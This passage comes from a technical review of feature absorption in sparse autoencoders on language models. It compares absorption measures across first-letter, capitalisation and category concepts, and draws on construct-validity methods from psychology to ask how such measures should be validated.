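Absorption was common only in sparse TopK SAEs. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, these SAEs showed absorption on 22 to 32% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%, and no ReLU SAE exceeded 7.8%.

But in the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent supplied the letter on the rest. These SAEs had no latent for the letter. Because of them, the correlation between the plain miss rate and the absorption rate was only 0.15 across the 36 SAEs. It rose to 0.95 when the team counted only misses where another latent that strongly favoured the letter fired. Some of that agreement follows from the definition of absorption, which requires another latent to supply the letter's direction.

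Weak encoding accounted for other misses. The main latent for B often missed Indonesian verbs that start with *ber-*, and the one for M often missed verbs that start with *meN-*, where N stands for a nasal sound that varies with the next letter. Of the missed verbs that the probe still classified correctly, another latent had absorbed only 1 of 84 *ber-* verbs and 6 of 243 *meN-* verbs. Chenhao Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the first letters of these words weakly. The probe's results on the smallest covers support this. The most common type missed only about 3% of its letter's tokens, but the probe classified just 36% of those correctly, compared with 97% of the tokens on which the latent fired.

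Across all the SAEs, absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that a letter's smallest cover missed. In TopK SAEs with at least 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less, it explained 50 to 71%. The 19% figure also seems to include tokens that the probe gets wrong, which a test for absorption normally leaves out. Someone who finds a letter's latent silent therefore needs to know the SAE's type and sparsity before guessing at the cause.

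Even in the sparse TopK SAEs, between 29 and 50% of the misses remain unexplained. In some, several latents may each carry a little of the information about the letter, which full absorption does not count. Other concepts in the same experiment were clearly spread across latents. For example, no single latent in any of the 36 SAEs reached an F1 score of 0.7 for tokens with both a leading space and a capital letter, but in 36% of the SAEs, a pair of latents reached that score when both had to fire. A test that required one main latent for this concept would record many misses even though the two latents jointly identify it.

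Absorption was spread over many latents. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, about 79 latents absorbed tokens of a given letter, and 26 of them absorbed half of those tokens. Most were specific to a word or word stem, and each typically accounted for about 1% of the main latent's misses. Finding one absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", therefore recovers very little of a letter latent's lost recall.

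### Fewer misses, but a worse latent

The same wide TopK design behaves quite differently at other sparsity levels. In the table, a latent is specific if it is not one of the main latents and at least half of its tokens belong to the letter.

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent fires when a specific latent fires | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a specific latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
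| Precision of the main latent | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| F1 score of the main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Absorption disappears by the time L0 reaches 640, but by then the main latent is nearly useless as a letter detector, because it fires on at least half of the tokens of almost nine letters. A latent can therefore have a low miss rate either because it has no gaps or because it fires on nearly everything, and only its precision distinguishes the two cases.

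The second row of the table is a set-based measure of absorption that needs labels but no probe. Across the TopK SAEs, it had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rate, but the two measures give different values. In a ReLU SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 187, the set-based measure found absorption on 3% of tokens and the probe-based one on 12%. Part of that difference may arise because one figure is a mean over letters and the other pools all tokens.

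### Overlap, or parent and child?

Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a parent-and-child relation in which the absorbed concept contains the absorbing one, as "starts with S" contains "short". Chenhao Zhang and colleagues instead describe it as an overlap between two of the model's concepts, neither of which contains the other. The SAE activates the more specific latent on the tokens the two concepts share.

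The main example comes from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its main latent for S, number 3477, misses 682 test tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Latent 2108 responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on "stasis" and "STOR" but also on "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Many tokens start with S or contain "st" without doing both.

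Latent 2108 is a much stronger absorber than the latent for "short". Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.476 with the S probe, about four times the figure for "short". On the eight tokens that the team lists, it contributes between 1.14 and 2.05 times the activation's total projection on the S direction, so something else in the reconstruction must cancel the excess. One could even call it a second main latent, in which case these 306 cases would be ordinary feature splitting. The F1 rule presumably excluded it because so many of the tokens it fires on start with other letters.

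To show that the example is typical, the team compared 7,067 absorbing latents with their main latents. No absorbing latent's firing set lay inside its main latent's, and in 99.99% of the pairs neither set contained the other. The parent-and-child account predicts the same result, so this is not evidence against it. In the toy example, the parent and child latents never fire together, so neither firing set contains the other, even though every instance of "short" starts with S. Comparing the two firing sets therefore cannot show how the concepts are related.

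Better evidence is that about half of the tokens an absorbing latent fires on do not start with the letter in question. A latent for a true child concept of "starts with H" should fire only on words that start with H. Many absorbing latents instead fire on words that share a meaning across languages, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Because "zuhause" does not start with H, that latent's concept overlaps with "starts with H" but is not a child of it.

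The figure of one half may still overstate the share of tokens outside the concept, because the main latents do not stand for exactly "starts with S" either. Every letter's smallest cover fired on 25 to 90% of the tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3 to 27% of the tokens with it in neither place. The latents seem to track something like "the letter near the start". "Estanding" falls outside the human label but may fall inside the model's broader concept. Measured against that concept, the share of outside tokens can only be the same or lower.

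### When does absorbing an overlapping concept pay?

A short calculation connects the two accounts. Suppose that a child concept c appears with the parent p in a fraction q of its occurrences and alone in the rest. Both directions have length one and are at right angles, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents reconstruct everything exactly, at an average cost per occurrence of

λ + qλ

The SAE can instead keep the parent latent off whenever c is present and give the child latent the decoder c + βp. If that latent always fires at strength 1, it leaves a squared error of (1 − β)² when the parent is present and β² when it is absent. The best choice is β = q, which gives a cost of

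λ + q(1 − q)

The merged latent gives a lower loss when λ > 1 − q. If the child never occurs without the parent, as in the toy example, q is 1 and any positive penalty favours absorption. The penalty has to exceed 0.05 if q is 0.95, and 0.5 if q is 0.5. Absorption can therefore happen without containment, but it needs the smallest penalty under containment. TopK SAEs have no λ, but the value of a freed place plays the same role, and it is highest when K is small.

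Absorption in a TopK SAE also works differently from absorption in the toy example, where subtracting the child brings the parent latent's score down to zero. In the TopK SAEs with K = 20, the main latent still had a positive score on 85 to 96% of the tokens where only a specific latent fired, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. The main latent stayed silent because other latents scored higher. At K = 80 and above, its median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so it was not always close to firing. A test that looks for a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder could miss such cases, because the encoder does not have to subtract the child as much to keep the latent silent.

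### Could the overlap account hold for categories?

"Dog" does fall under "animal", at least when the word names the animal. Theoretical work on absorption often starts from this kind of hierarchy. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "Dog" as the parent of four breeds. In its example of absorption, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to Golden Retrievers, Huskies and German Shepherds. The paper proves that hierarchies can produce such patterns as partial minima of the loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss.

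*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that absorption within such families should eventually disappear as SAEs grow. In its model, each parent has two children, and exactly one of them is active whenever the parent is. A small SAE learns one latent for the whole family. A medium-sized SAE learns a latent for each parent–child combination but none for the parent alone, and a large one learns separate latents for the parent and both children. In the first-letter experiments, absorption was still rising at 65,000 latents, so either those SAEs count as medium-sized or the theory leaves out something important about letters.

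The concept "dog" falls within "animal", but a "dog" latent might also fire on "leash", "kennel" or "hot dog". Its tokens would then only partly overlap with the animal words, much as the "st" latent's tokens partly overlap with the S-words. The overlap account could therefore be correct for the latents even if the parent-and-child account is correct for the concepts. To test this, an experimenter would have to label each occurrence in context and count how many of the absorbing latent's firings fall outside the category.

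Chenhao Zhang and colleagues come close to this with hand-written word lists, such as weekdays and months, which they group under broader concepts such as "time". The smallest cover of a list and that of its group were incomparable in 60% of the comparisons, against 13% when random subsets of the group replaced the lists. This is not evidence of absorption, because across the nested concepts in the study, the broader concept's cover still fired on most of the narrower concept's tokens in 78 to 98% of cases. So the "time" latent usually fires on weekdays, and the two latents are incomparable because the "weekday" latent also fires on many tokens that the "time" latent doesn't.

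The study includes a list of animals but no broader group above it, so it doesn't test absorption between "dog" and "animal". Every word appeared in a prompt about first letters, which may bring out spelling more than meaning. The team says that only lexical features are visible in this set-up.

Some category latents in the same SAEs do stay active on their members. For example, the latents for Reuters and CNN both lie inside a latent for news media. The team used a language model to describe 40 pairs in which the broader latent fired on under 1% of tokens, and checked the descriptions on new tokens. In 70% of the pairs, the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one. This doesn't show how often category latents stay active on their members, because the team selected pairs in which one latent lay inside the other, which excluded any fully absorbed pair.

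### Testing a hierarchy through co-firing

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose requirements for a hierarchy of latents that need no labels. Each latent should have a coherent meaning, children should be more specific than their parents, and siblings should resemble one another. Four further requirements concern how the latents fire:

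- When a child fires, its parent should fire too.
- When both fire, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child.
- When a parent fires, at least one of its children should often fire.
- The strength of the parent should rise with the strength of its children.

The first and last of these bear directly on absorption. Grandien and colleagues measure them as

activation implication = P(parent fires | child fires)

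conditional correlation = Spearman correlation between the parent's strength and the strongest child's strength, over inputs where at least one child fires

In hard absorption, the parent latent is off when the child latent fires, which lowers activation implication. In soft absorption, both latents fire, but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Halfway along Chanin and colleagues' path between clean and absorbing dictionaries, the parent's encoder is p − 0.5c and the child's decoder is c + 0.5p. If the parent concept always has strength 1, the latents fire as follows.

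| Strength of the child concept | Child latent | Parent latent, clean dictionary | Parent latent, soft absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct these inputs exactly, and both have an activation implication of 1. With soft absorption, the conditional correlation is −1. A test that records only whether the parent latent fires would miss soft absorption, but mean absorption, one of the two scores in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, can detect it.

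Grandien and colleagues used only image data, training six SAE designs on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal Gemma-4 E2B. Most of these designs do not specify which latent is the parent of which, so the team linked two latents when one fired at least 90% of the time that the other did, weighted by how strongly the other fired. In the TopK SAE for CLIP, this linked 2,120 of the 6,144 latents into 225 parent–child groups. A Matryoshka variant with nested sparsity levels gave 3,341 latents in 1,372 groups and was the only design with many latents below the second level.

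The 90% rule keeps activation implication high by design and excludes the worst cases of hard absorption. For letters, activation implication is 41% at an L0 of 40 and 91% at an L0 of 160 (first row of the letter table above). A typical letter pair would therefore get no link in the sparser SAE, and the graph would not show the absorption there.

When the team linked latents by a similarity score instead, activation implication was substantially lower. For an SAE trained by matching pursuit, which reconstructs each input in successive steps, it was 0.122, with a conditional correlation of 0.336. Absorption isn't the obvious explanation, because the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of that graph's links. If the supposed child is the more general concept, we shouldn't expect the supposed parent to fire every time the child does.

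### How strong is the evidence for soft absorption?

Conditional correlation was positive on average for every design, but each also had a substantial number of groups with a negative correlation, which Grandien and colleagues identify as soft absorption. The plain TopK SAE scored low on conditional correlation and on the requirement that parents be at least as strong as their children. Matryoshka SAEs did better overall but still showed soft absorption.

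A low positive score is weak evidence of a fault. In a clean dictionary, the parent latent's strength depends only on how strongly the parent concept is present. If the strengths of the parent and child concepts vary independently in the data, the correlation will be near zero even without absorption. Grandien and colleagues expect a positive correlation because evidence for a child is also evidence for its parent. But they mention an exception, in which a model is more certain that a picture contains an egg than that the egg comes from a chicken.

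Negative correlations are more suspicious, but they too have other possible causes. The calculation includes inputs on which the parent latent is off, so hard absorption also lowers the score. The team also normalised the embeddings before training, and if that gave them all the same length, a stronger child component would leave less length for the parent component even before the SAE processed the embedding. Probe scores for the same two concepts would help identify the cause. If the parent's probe score stays level while the parent latent weakens, the SAE is responsible.

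The researchers checked part of their method against ImageNet, a labelled image collection with a known hierarchy of classes. As expected, the child class was more specific than its parent in 94% of the links. This check covers the scores for meaning but not the scores for firing, which have no comparable reference.

Parent and child latents can score highly for firing together without forming a sensible category. In one SAE design with a built-in hierarchy, parents and children fired together consistently, but most of the children had no clear relation to their parents. In another SAE, trained on CLIP, a single parent latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, where the word "pool" can refer to both swimming and billiards. So even in a model of images, a latent that looks like a category can group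 things because they share a word.

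## Do tests built on first letters work for other concepts?

Anyone who can train a probe for a new concept can compute a directional absorption score for it, but the score may not mean the same thing as it does for first letters. In the few attempts so far, the directional score has disagreed with the ablation measure on one concept and ranked SAEs differently on another set of concepts.

Nearly all evidence about absorption in trained models comes from first-letter spelling, as Jakub Dvořák (kubadvorak) points out. When Chanin and colleagues announced their findings on LessWrong, they listed as limitations that they had studied only one model, one SAE design and one task. Their paper now covers SAEs for other models but uses the same task. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* adds a second level by treating two-letter beginnings such as "st" as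 children of single letters, but these are still spelling concepts. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues tabulate nine kinds of metric for learned dictionaries and the known cases where each disagrees with another measure or a reference, but the table does not include absorption scores.

No published study seems to have run both a directional and a decoder-based test on both word-form and category concepts in the same SAEs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Seyed Arshan Dalili and Mehrdad Mahdavi, comes closest. It scores the same SAEs on first letters and on ten families of concepts, but only with the directional measure. Dvořák compared the directional and ablation measures, but only on word-form concepts. Zhang and colleagues used decoder vectors in their WordNet test, but did not test letters.

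| | Concepts | Directional | Ablation | Decoder-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalili and Mahdavi | First letters, ten families | Yes | No | No |
| Dvořák | First and last letters, capitals, suffixes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | WordNet noun families | No | No | Yes |

### Capital letters

Dvořák self-published his audit in 2026. He first tested first letters to check that his set-up worked. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. The curve had the same shape as the one in *SAEBench*, but the rates were about a third as high. He attributes the lower rates to better training of Google's SAEs.

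Absorption rates for last letters followed a curve similar to the one for first letters, but were somewhat higher at medium and high L0. So absorption is not unique to first letters. But the test extends easily to last letters because a last letter, like a first letter, is one of 26 possible answers, depends only on spelling, and is shared by thousands of words.

Capitalisation differs more, since it has only two possible answers and each may apply to about half of a vocabulary. For this concept, Dvořák's directional measure counted a token if one latent other than the main ones dominated the contributions along the probe direction. He set the dominance ratio at 3, so the latent presumably had to contribute three times as much as the runner-up.

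| | Directional measure | Ablation measure |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.53 | 0.045 on Gemma-2-9B |
| Is capitalised | 0.12 | 0 of 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B, 0 of 273 on Gemma-2-9B |
| Random direction | 0.03 | |

(The 0.53 for first letters is far above the rates in his first-letter curve, probably because it is a share of the tokens that the main latents miss and not of all tokens.)

The directional result for capitals is based on 130 tokens, so 0.12 means 16 tokens, compared with about four for a random direction. The 95% confidence intervals, 7.7 to 19.1% and 1.4 to 8.1%, overlap slightly. The signal is probably real but small. The zero results are more certain. The larger model had none in 273 tokens, so its true rate is unlikely to exceed about 1%. The smaller model had none in 727, so its limit is about half that.

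Dvořák tested two mundane explanations for the zeros, and his results count against both. The first is that the model can't tell whether a word is capitalised, so there would be no correct answers for switching off a latent to spoil. Gemma-2-9B answered correctly 91% of the time. The second is that the ablation measure doesn't work at the layer he chose. At the same layer and L0, it detected absorption for first letters at a rate of 0.045, which would mean about 12 cases in 273 tokens. He also lowered the model's spelling accuracy to nearly 90% by giving it fewer examples or corrupted ones, and the measure still detected absorption for first letters at a rate of 0.017 to 0.035. Even the lower rate implies four or five cases in 273 tokens, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%.

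In the same experiment, the ablation rate for first letters rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 97%, while the directional score stayed near 0.60. Ablation rates for hard and easy concepts are therefore comparable only if the model answers both about equally well. The directional score avoids this problem because it doesn't change with accuracy, but that also means it can't show whether the model is able to use the concept at all.

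Dvořák also tried all-capital words and common suffixes, but he had only 9 to 33 tokens for each and treats these results as anecdotal. Even a count of zero in 33 tokens would be consistent with a true rate of 9%. His finding is therefore limited to one property, one family of models and one way of training SAEs. He has not yet shown a case where trusting the directional score would mislead someone. He says work on other SAE designs and a second property is under way.

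### Over-reporting or missed absorption?

Dvořák concludes that the directional measure over-reports relative to the ablation measure. He suspects that an SAE with 16,000 latents spreads a concept as common as capitalisation over several of them through feature hedging. One of these latents may then happen to contribute most along the probe direction even though the model doesn't rely on it as a substitute.

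The ablation measure could also be missing some absorption, because it doesn't detect latents that absorb a concept together. But that alone can't explain the disagreement, because the directional measure also required one dominant latent, and one latent did stand out along the probe direction on those 16 tokens.

The number of answers offers another reason for ablation to miss cases. Chanin and colleagues chose their required lead of 1.0 for a question with 26 answers. Suppose that a model gives the correct letter a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly over the other 25. Its margin m is then

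ln(0.90 / 0.004) = 5.4

On a yes-or-no question with the same 90%, the margin is

ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2

A lead of 1.0 is 18% of the first margin but 45% of the second. If Dvořák kept the original lead, a latent had to account for a much larger share of the model's answer to qualify for capitals than for first letters. His control for accuracy doesn't remove this difference, since a model that gets 90% of first letters right is still choosing among 26 letters.

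The probe may also be at fault if it partly detects names or sentence openings rather than capitalization alone. A latent for surnames could then contribute the most along the probe direction but have no effect on the model's answer about whether a word has a capital. The directional score would measure a real contribution, but to the wrong concept.

Two further ablations would help decide between these explanations. The first is to switch off all the contributing latents together. If this lowers the margin a lot, the absorption was shared; otherwise, the directional score over-reported absorption. The second is to remove only the probe component from the dominant latent on the 16 tokens, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". For now, the zeros are good evidence that Gemma rarely relies on a single substitute latent for capitalisation. They are weaker evidence about the mean absorption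 score in *SAEBench*, which allows up to three absorbing latents and which Dvořák's comparison did not use.

### The ten families

Dalili and Mahdavi used families of everyday words: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family has 4 to 16 members. They drew occurrences of these words from the Pile, a large collection of text, whereas the letter benchmark puts every word into the same kind of prompt.

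Some of these are not taxonomic concepts like "fruit" or "mammal". France is a particular country, not a kind of country, and the same goes for US cities. Weekdays, months and seasons are short, fixed lists that repeat in a cycle, and numbers have an order. Animals are the clearest taxonomy, with levels such as "mammal" between the members and the top. The published scores are averages over all ten families, so they can't show whether the results for animals are similar to those for months.

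English also capitalises half of the families (weekdays, months, countries, cities and languages), so the capital alone would make their names easy to tell from ordinary background words. Some labels are also doubtful. Dalili and Mahdavi kept "May" and "March" only where they referred to dates in a separate steering experiment, but they mention no such filter in their account of the absorption test. If the sample includes "may" as a verb, a month latent that does not activate on it is correct.

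They compared three ordinary designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs) with their own, SASA. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. SASA replaces single latents with groups of six decoder vectors that switch on and off together, so that one unit can represent a concept with several dimensions. All the SAEs read layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The table gives mean absorption in per cent for dictionaries with 24,576 decoder vectors, averaged over three training runs.

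| | Letters, L0 = 60 | Letters, 120 | Letters, 240 | Families, L0 = 60 | Families, 120 | Families, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

At an L0 of 120, SASA's family score is 23.9%, about half the best ordinary design's 46.4%. Across three dictionary sizes and three levels of L0, SASA has the lowest family score in all nine combinations, but the lowest letter score in only four. Its lead on families is sometimes too small to be meaningful. In the largest dictionary at an L0 of 240, it scores 58.1% against 58.6%, and the runs vary by several points.

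### Why the rankings change

The letter test and the family test score SASA differently. For letters, Dalili and Mahdavi score each of the six vectors in a group separately. For families, they score the whole group as one unit, so the result doesn't depend on which vectors in the group respond. This is reasonable for a design built around groups. But if one vector in a group responds to weekdays in general and another responds to Monday, a shift from the first to the second would count as absorption under the letter test's scoring but not under the family test's.

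Group size strongly affects SASA's family score. With groups of two instead of six, the score at an L0 of 120 rises from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka figure, while the letter score only rises from 11.3% to 13.9%. This is consistent with families needing several dimensions, but also with larger units firing on more things and so having fewer gaps. One SASA group in GPT-2, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons. A unit that broad would rarely fail to fire on a weekday, and the absorption score doesn't penalize its lack of precision.

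Comparing TopK with Matryoshka is fairer because both tests score them by single latents. On letters, TopK has the lower mean absorption in all nine combinations of size and L0. On families, Matryoshka has the lower score in four of the nine. Two of those differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The other two, at an L0 of 60 in the two larger dictionaries, are substantial (32.0% for Matryoshka against 49.2% for TopK, and 29.1% against 38.7%). Someone choosing between these designs by the letter benchmark would always pick TopK, even where it does worse on families.

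The letter scores are unusual, however. In Dvořák's test and in earlier work on Gemma, absorption became less common as L0 rose. In GPT-2, mean absorption on letters is higher at an L0 of 240 than at 60 for all three ordinary designs, at every dictionary size. Matryoshka SAEs, which earlier work found to reduce absorption, have the highest letter scores in the table. The ranking on letters may therefore depend as much on these particular SAEs as on letters. An L0 of 240 is high for a model whose activations have only 768 dimensions, and Shi and colleagues describe evidence that SAEs with too many active latents can learn degenerate mixtures of concepts. Repeating the family test on Gemma, where the letter results are better understood, would help.

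### Where a transfer can go wrong

The rules of the tests depend on several features of the first-letter task. The table separates problems that experiments have shown from problems inferred only from the rules or from what researchers know about categories.

| What changes | What it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in a family point in similar directions | Cosine cut-offs | Shown that the cut-off alters letter scores; effect on families inferred |
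| Each member is a large share of the concept | Choice of main latents | Inferred from the scoring rule |
| Many latents share the concept | Ablation rate, full absorption | Sharing shown for months; effect on the scores inferred |
| The number of correct and incorrect answers | Ablation rate | Inferred |
| Other attributes go along with the concept | Concept direction | Inferred |

**Cosine cut-offs.** The minimum cosines of 0.025 and 0.1 come from work on letters, mostly in a model with 2,304 dimensions. GPT-2 has 768, so random directions overlap more, and about one in four passes the lower cut-off, compared with one in nine in Gemma-2-2B. In the GPT-2 letter tests at an L0 of 60, TopK scores higher on full absorption (22.0%) than on mean absorption (11.6%), although full absorption is meant to be the stricter test. This can happen only because full absorption requires a cosine of only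 0.025, while mean absorption requires 0.1. When the main latents are inactive, a latent that supplies 40% of the letter's direction counts in both tests if its cosine is at least 0.1. So for at least a tenth of the tokens, whether absorption is counted depends on the cut-off.

The cut-off may exclude almost nothing when the concepts belong to a family, such as animals. Under the parent-plus-residual formula, a child's vector has a cosine above 0.1 with its parent's unless the residual is at least about ten times as long as the part they share. Nearly every latent for an animal would therefore pass the cut-off, while most latents for S-words might fail it.

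**Large members.** The rule for choosing main latents adds a latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Suppose that a "weekday" latent fires on every weekday except Monday, and that a "Monday" latent fills the gap. Each fires only where it should, and all seven days are equally common. This is absorption of the plainest kind. If a child makes up a share s of the concept's instances, adding its latent raises the F1 score by

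s / (2 − s)

For Monday, s is 1/7 and the gain is 0.077, so the rule makes the "Monday" latent a second main latent and the test reports no absorption. For one word among 2,000 that begin with S, the gain is 0.00025, and the test counts the same arrangement as absorption. The gain passes 0.03 when s is about 6%, so in a family of 16 or fewer equally common members, the rule would treat every clean case like Monday as ordinary splitting.

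The measured family scores are far from zero, so the pattern in real SAEs must be messier than one clean gap per member. The latent that fills a gap may also fire outside the family, which lowers its precision, or several latents may each cover some of the contexts where Monday occurs. The test could still be missing the clearest cases of absorption and counting less clear ones.

Small families can also produce absorption where there is none. Imagine a model with a separate, orthogonal direction for each of the 12 months and no direction that the months share. A probe can still detect months by adding up the 12 directions:

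p = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₂) / √12

A latent for April then has a cosine of 1/√12 (0.29) with the probe and accounts for all of the probe's projection on "April". If this latent is not among the main latents, the test will count April as fully absorbed, although the model has no "month" direction to absorb. The first-letter test uses at most ten main latents, and if the family version has the same limit, two of the twelve month latents would be excluded. With 2,000 words instead of 12 months, the cosine would be 0.022, below both cut-offs.

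Testing a probe on category members left out of its training would show whether it had only learned a list. The letter benchmark does this by testing its probes on words that were not in their training data. Dalili and Mahdavi instead split the examples of each member between training and testing, so their probe was trained on every month. They can't tell from its accuracy whether it found a direction shared by the months or learned the 12 months separately.

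**Many absorbers.** For months, the spreading is visible. In an SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 with the dominant contributions accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation on those names. Months form a ring in Mistral's activations, and the two researchers prove that a standard SAE needs many latents to cover a shape like that. If a concept fills a space of d dimensions and only k latents may fire for it at once, with k smaller than d, the number of decoder vectors needed to bring the error down to ε is at least

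C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activations and C is a constant. For a ring with one active latent, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the error at least doubles this minimum. With d = 3, halving the error quadruples it. A concept with a single direction needs just one latent.

The theorem is about splitting and doesn't establish absorption. If a dozen latents each supply a little of the "month" direction, both the ablation rate and full absorption will be low. In the three ordinary designs, full absorption for families at an L0 of 120 was 25 to 30%, while mean absorption was 46 to 55%. The difference could arise because several latents share a direction or because the main latents fire too weakly.

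When a prompt has several correct answers, as "A dog is a kind of" does, subtracting the average of the other logits counts some correct answers as errors. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers. Dalili and Mahdavi did this for month names in Mistral-7B, using prompts that repeated a sentence and stopped just before the month. Removing the part of the activation in one month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Doing the same with the next-best month group's subspace lowered it only to 85.9%.

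Ablation can work for a family with a fixed list of names, but this experiment doesn't isolate the general concept because the model only has to copy a name from earlier in the prompt. Damage to "April" alone could lower the total as much as damage to "month". Animals are even harder to test because nobody can list every acceptable continuation.

Members of a family tend to share more other attributes than words with the same first letter do. Dalili and Mahdavi train each family probe to separate members from background tokens, so, as with the probe for politicians, a probe for weekdays may partly detect calendar words in general, and one for languages may detect capitals or nationality. The test would then wrongly count latents for those attributes as absorbing the family. Comparing each family with near neighbours, such as languages with countries, would make this less likely.

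### Claims of less absorption

Developers of new SAE designs often report lower absorption, so readers have to check which concepts they tested. *Tree SAE* reports that its design matches or exceeds the best existing SAEs on absorption, but it measures absorption with first-letter tasks. Its examples of hierarchy involve other concepts, such as a latent for expressions of time ("weekdays", "today", "morning") with narrower latents below it. The paper also describes a latent that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". This latent seems to be a child of the time latent, even though the two concepts are unrelated, because the time latent always fires weakly on those words. The firing test therefore cannot find a gap.

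A Tree SAE assigns each latent one parent and lets it fire only when the parent does, so the parent has no gaps where its assigned children fire. But "dog" belongs under both "starts with D" and "animal", and the tree allows it only one parent. If the "dog" latent is placed under "animal", it can still absorb "starts with D", and if it is placed under "starts with D", it can still absorb "animal". A low absorption score on first letters might therefore come with more absorption of categories. Checking this requires testing both kinds of concept on the same SAE.

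*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also claims to reduce absorption, which it illustrates with a "starts with S" latent that misses "short" and "small". Its training method adds a penalty for using redundant latents. It treats a latent as redundant when its decoder vector resembles its nearest neighbour's, and weights the penalty by the square of their cosine. An absorbing latent for a letter with a cosine of 0.12 would get a weight of 0.014, while a category child with a cosine of 0.89 would get 0.79. Jin and colleagues assume that distinct concepts are nearly orthogonal, which is reasonable for unrelated words but not for mammals and birds. The method may therefore penalise category latents much more than letter latents, and could discourage some that a reader would want to keep.

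Conversely, one design was made for categories, but nobody has given it an absorption score. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) stack one SAE for each level of a taxonomy and train the unit for "mammal" to respond whenever a unit for one of its members does. (This is not the Guo who compared probes with interventions.) One experiment used 18 kinds of animal, arranged under 6 intermediate groups and 2 top groups. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on questions about these animals so that it could answer them all correctly. This deals with the problem of open-ended answers, but the results then describe a model that had been trained on the taxonomy.

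Their main test checks whether the most active unit at each level is the correct one. Some unit always ranks first, so the test can record a wrong unit but not a latent that failed to activate. They also tried to change the model's answer by swapping one concept's unit for another's. A simpler SAE with labelled units but no stacked levels identified concepts about as well, but its swaps succeeded only 5.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for TaxoSAE. As with capital letters in Gemma, a unit that tracks a concept well may have little influence on how the model uses that concept.

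## How should a measure be validated before it is used on a new kind of concept?

The formula for an absorption score gives a number for any concept that has a probe, whether or not that number measures absorption. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They use the term "construct validity" for evidence that a score measures what its name says. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly.

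Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no further evidence. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because the test might measure academic ambition instead, and it takes other studies to rule that out. Similarly, Dvořák's finding that one latent dominated the probe direction on 16 of 130 tokens needs no validation, but interpreting those tokens as cases of absorption does.

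Outside toy experiments, nobody knows the right answer, so evidence for an absorption score has to come from several imperfect sources.

### Concepts against measures

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The association test was unreliable, which limits how high the second set of correlations could be, but the ratings clearly had much more in common with each other than with a second measurement of the same trait.

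To separate the two influences, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. They then look for four things:

1. Scores for the same trait by different methods agree substantially.
2. They agree more than scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They agree more than scores for different traits by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

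The first is convergent validity, and the other three are discriminant validity.

For absorption, the subjects are SAEs instead of schoolchildren. The traits are absorption of first letters and of animal categories, and the methods are the directional and ablation measures. Here are invented scores for five SAEs, in per cent.

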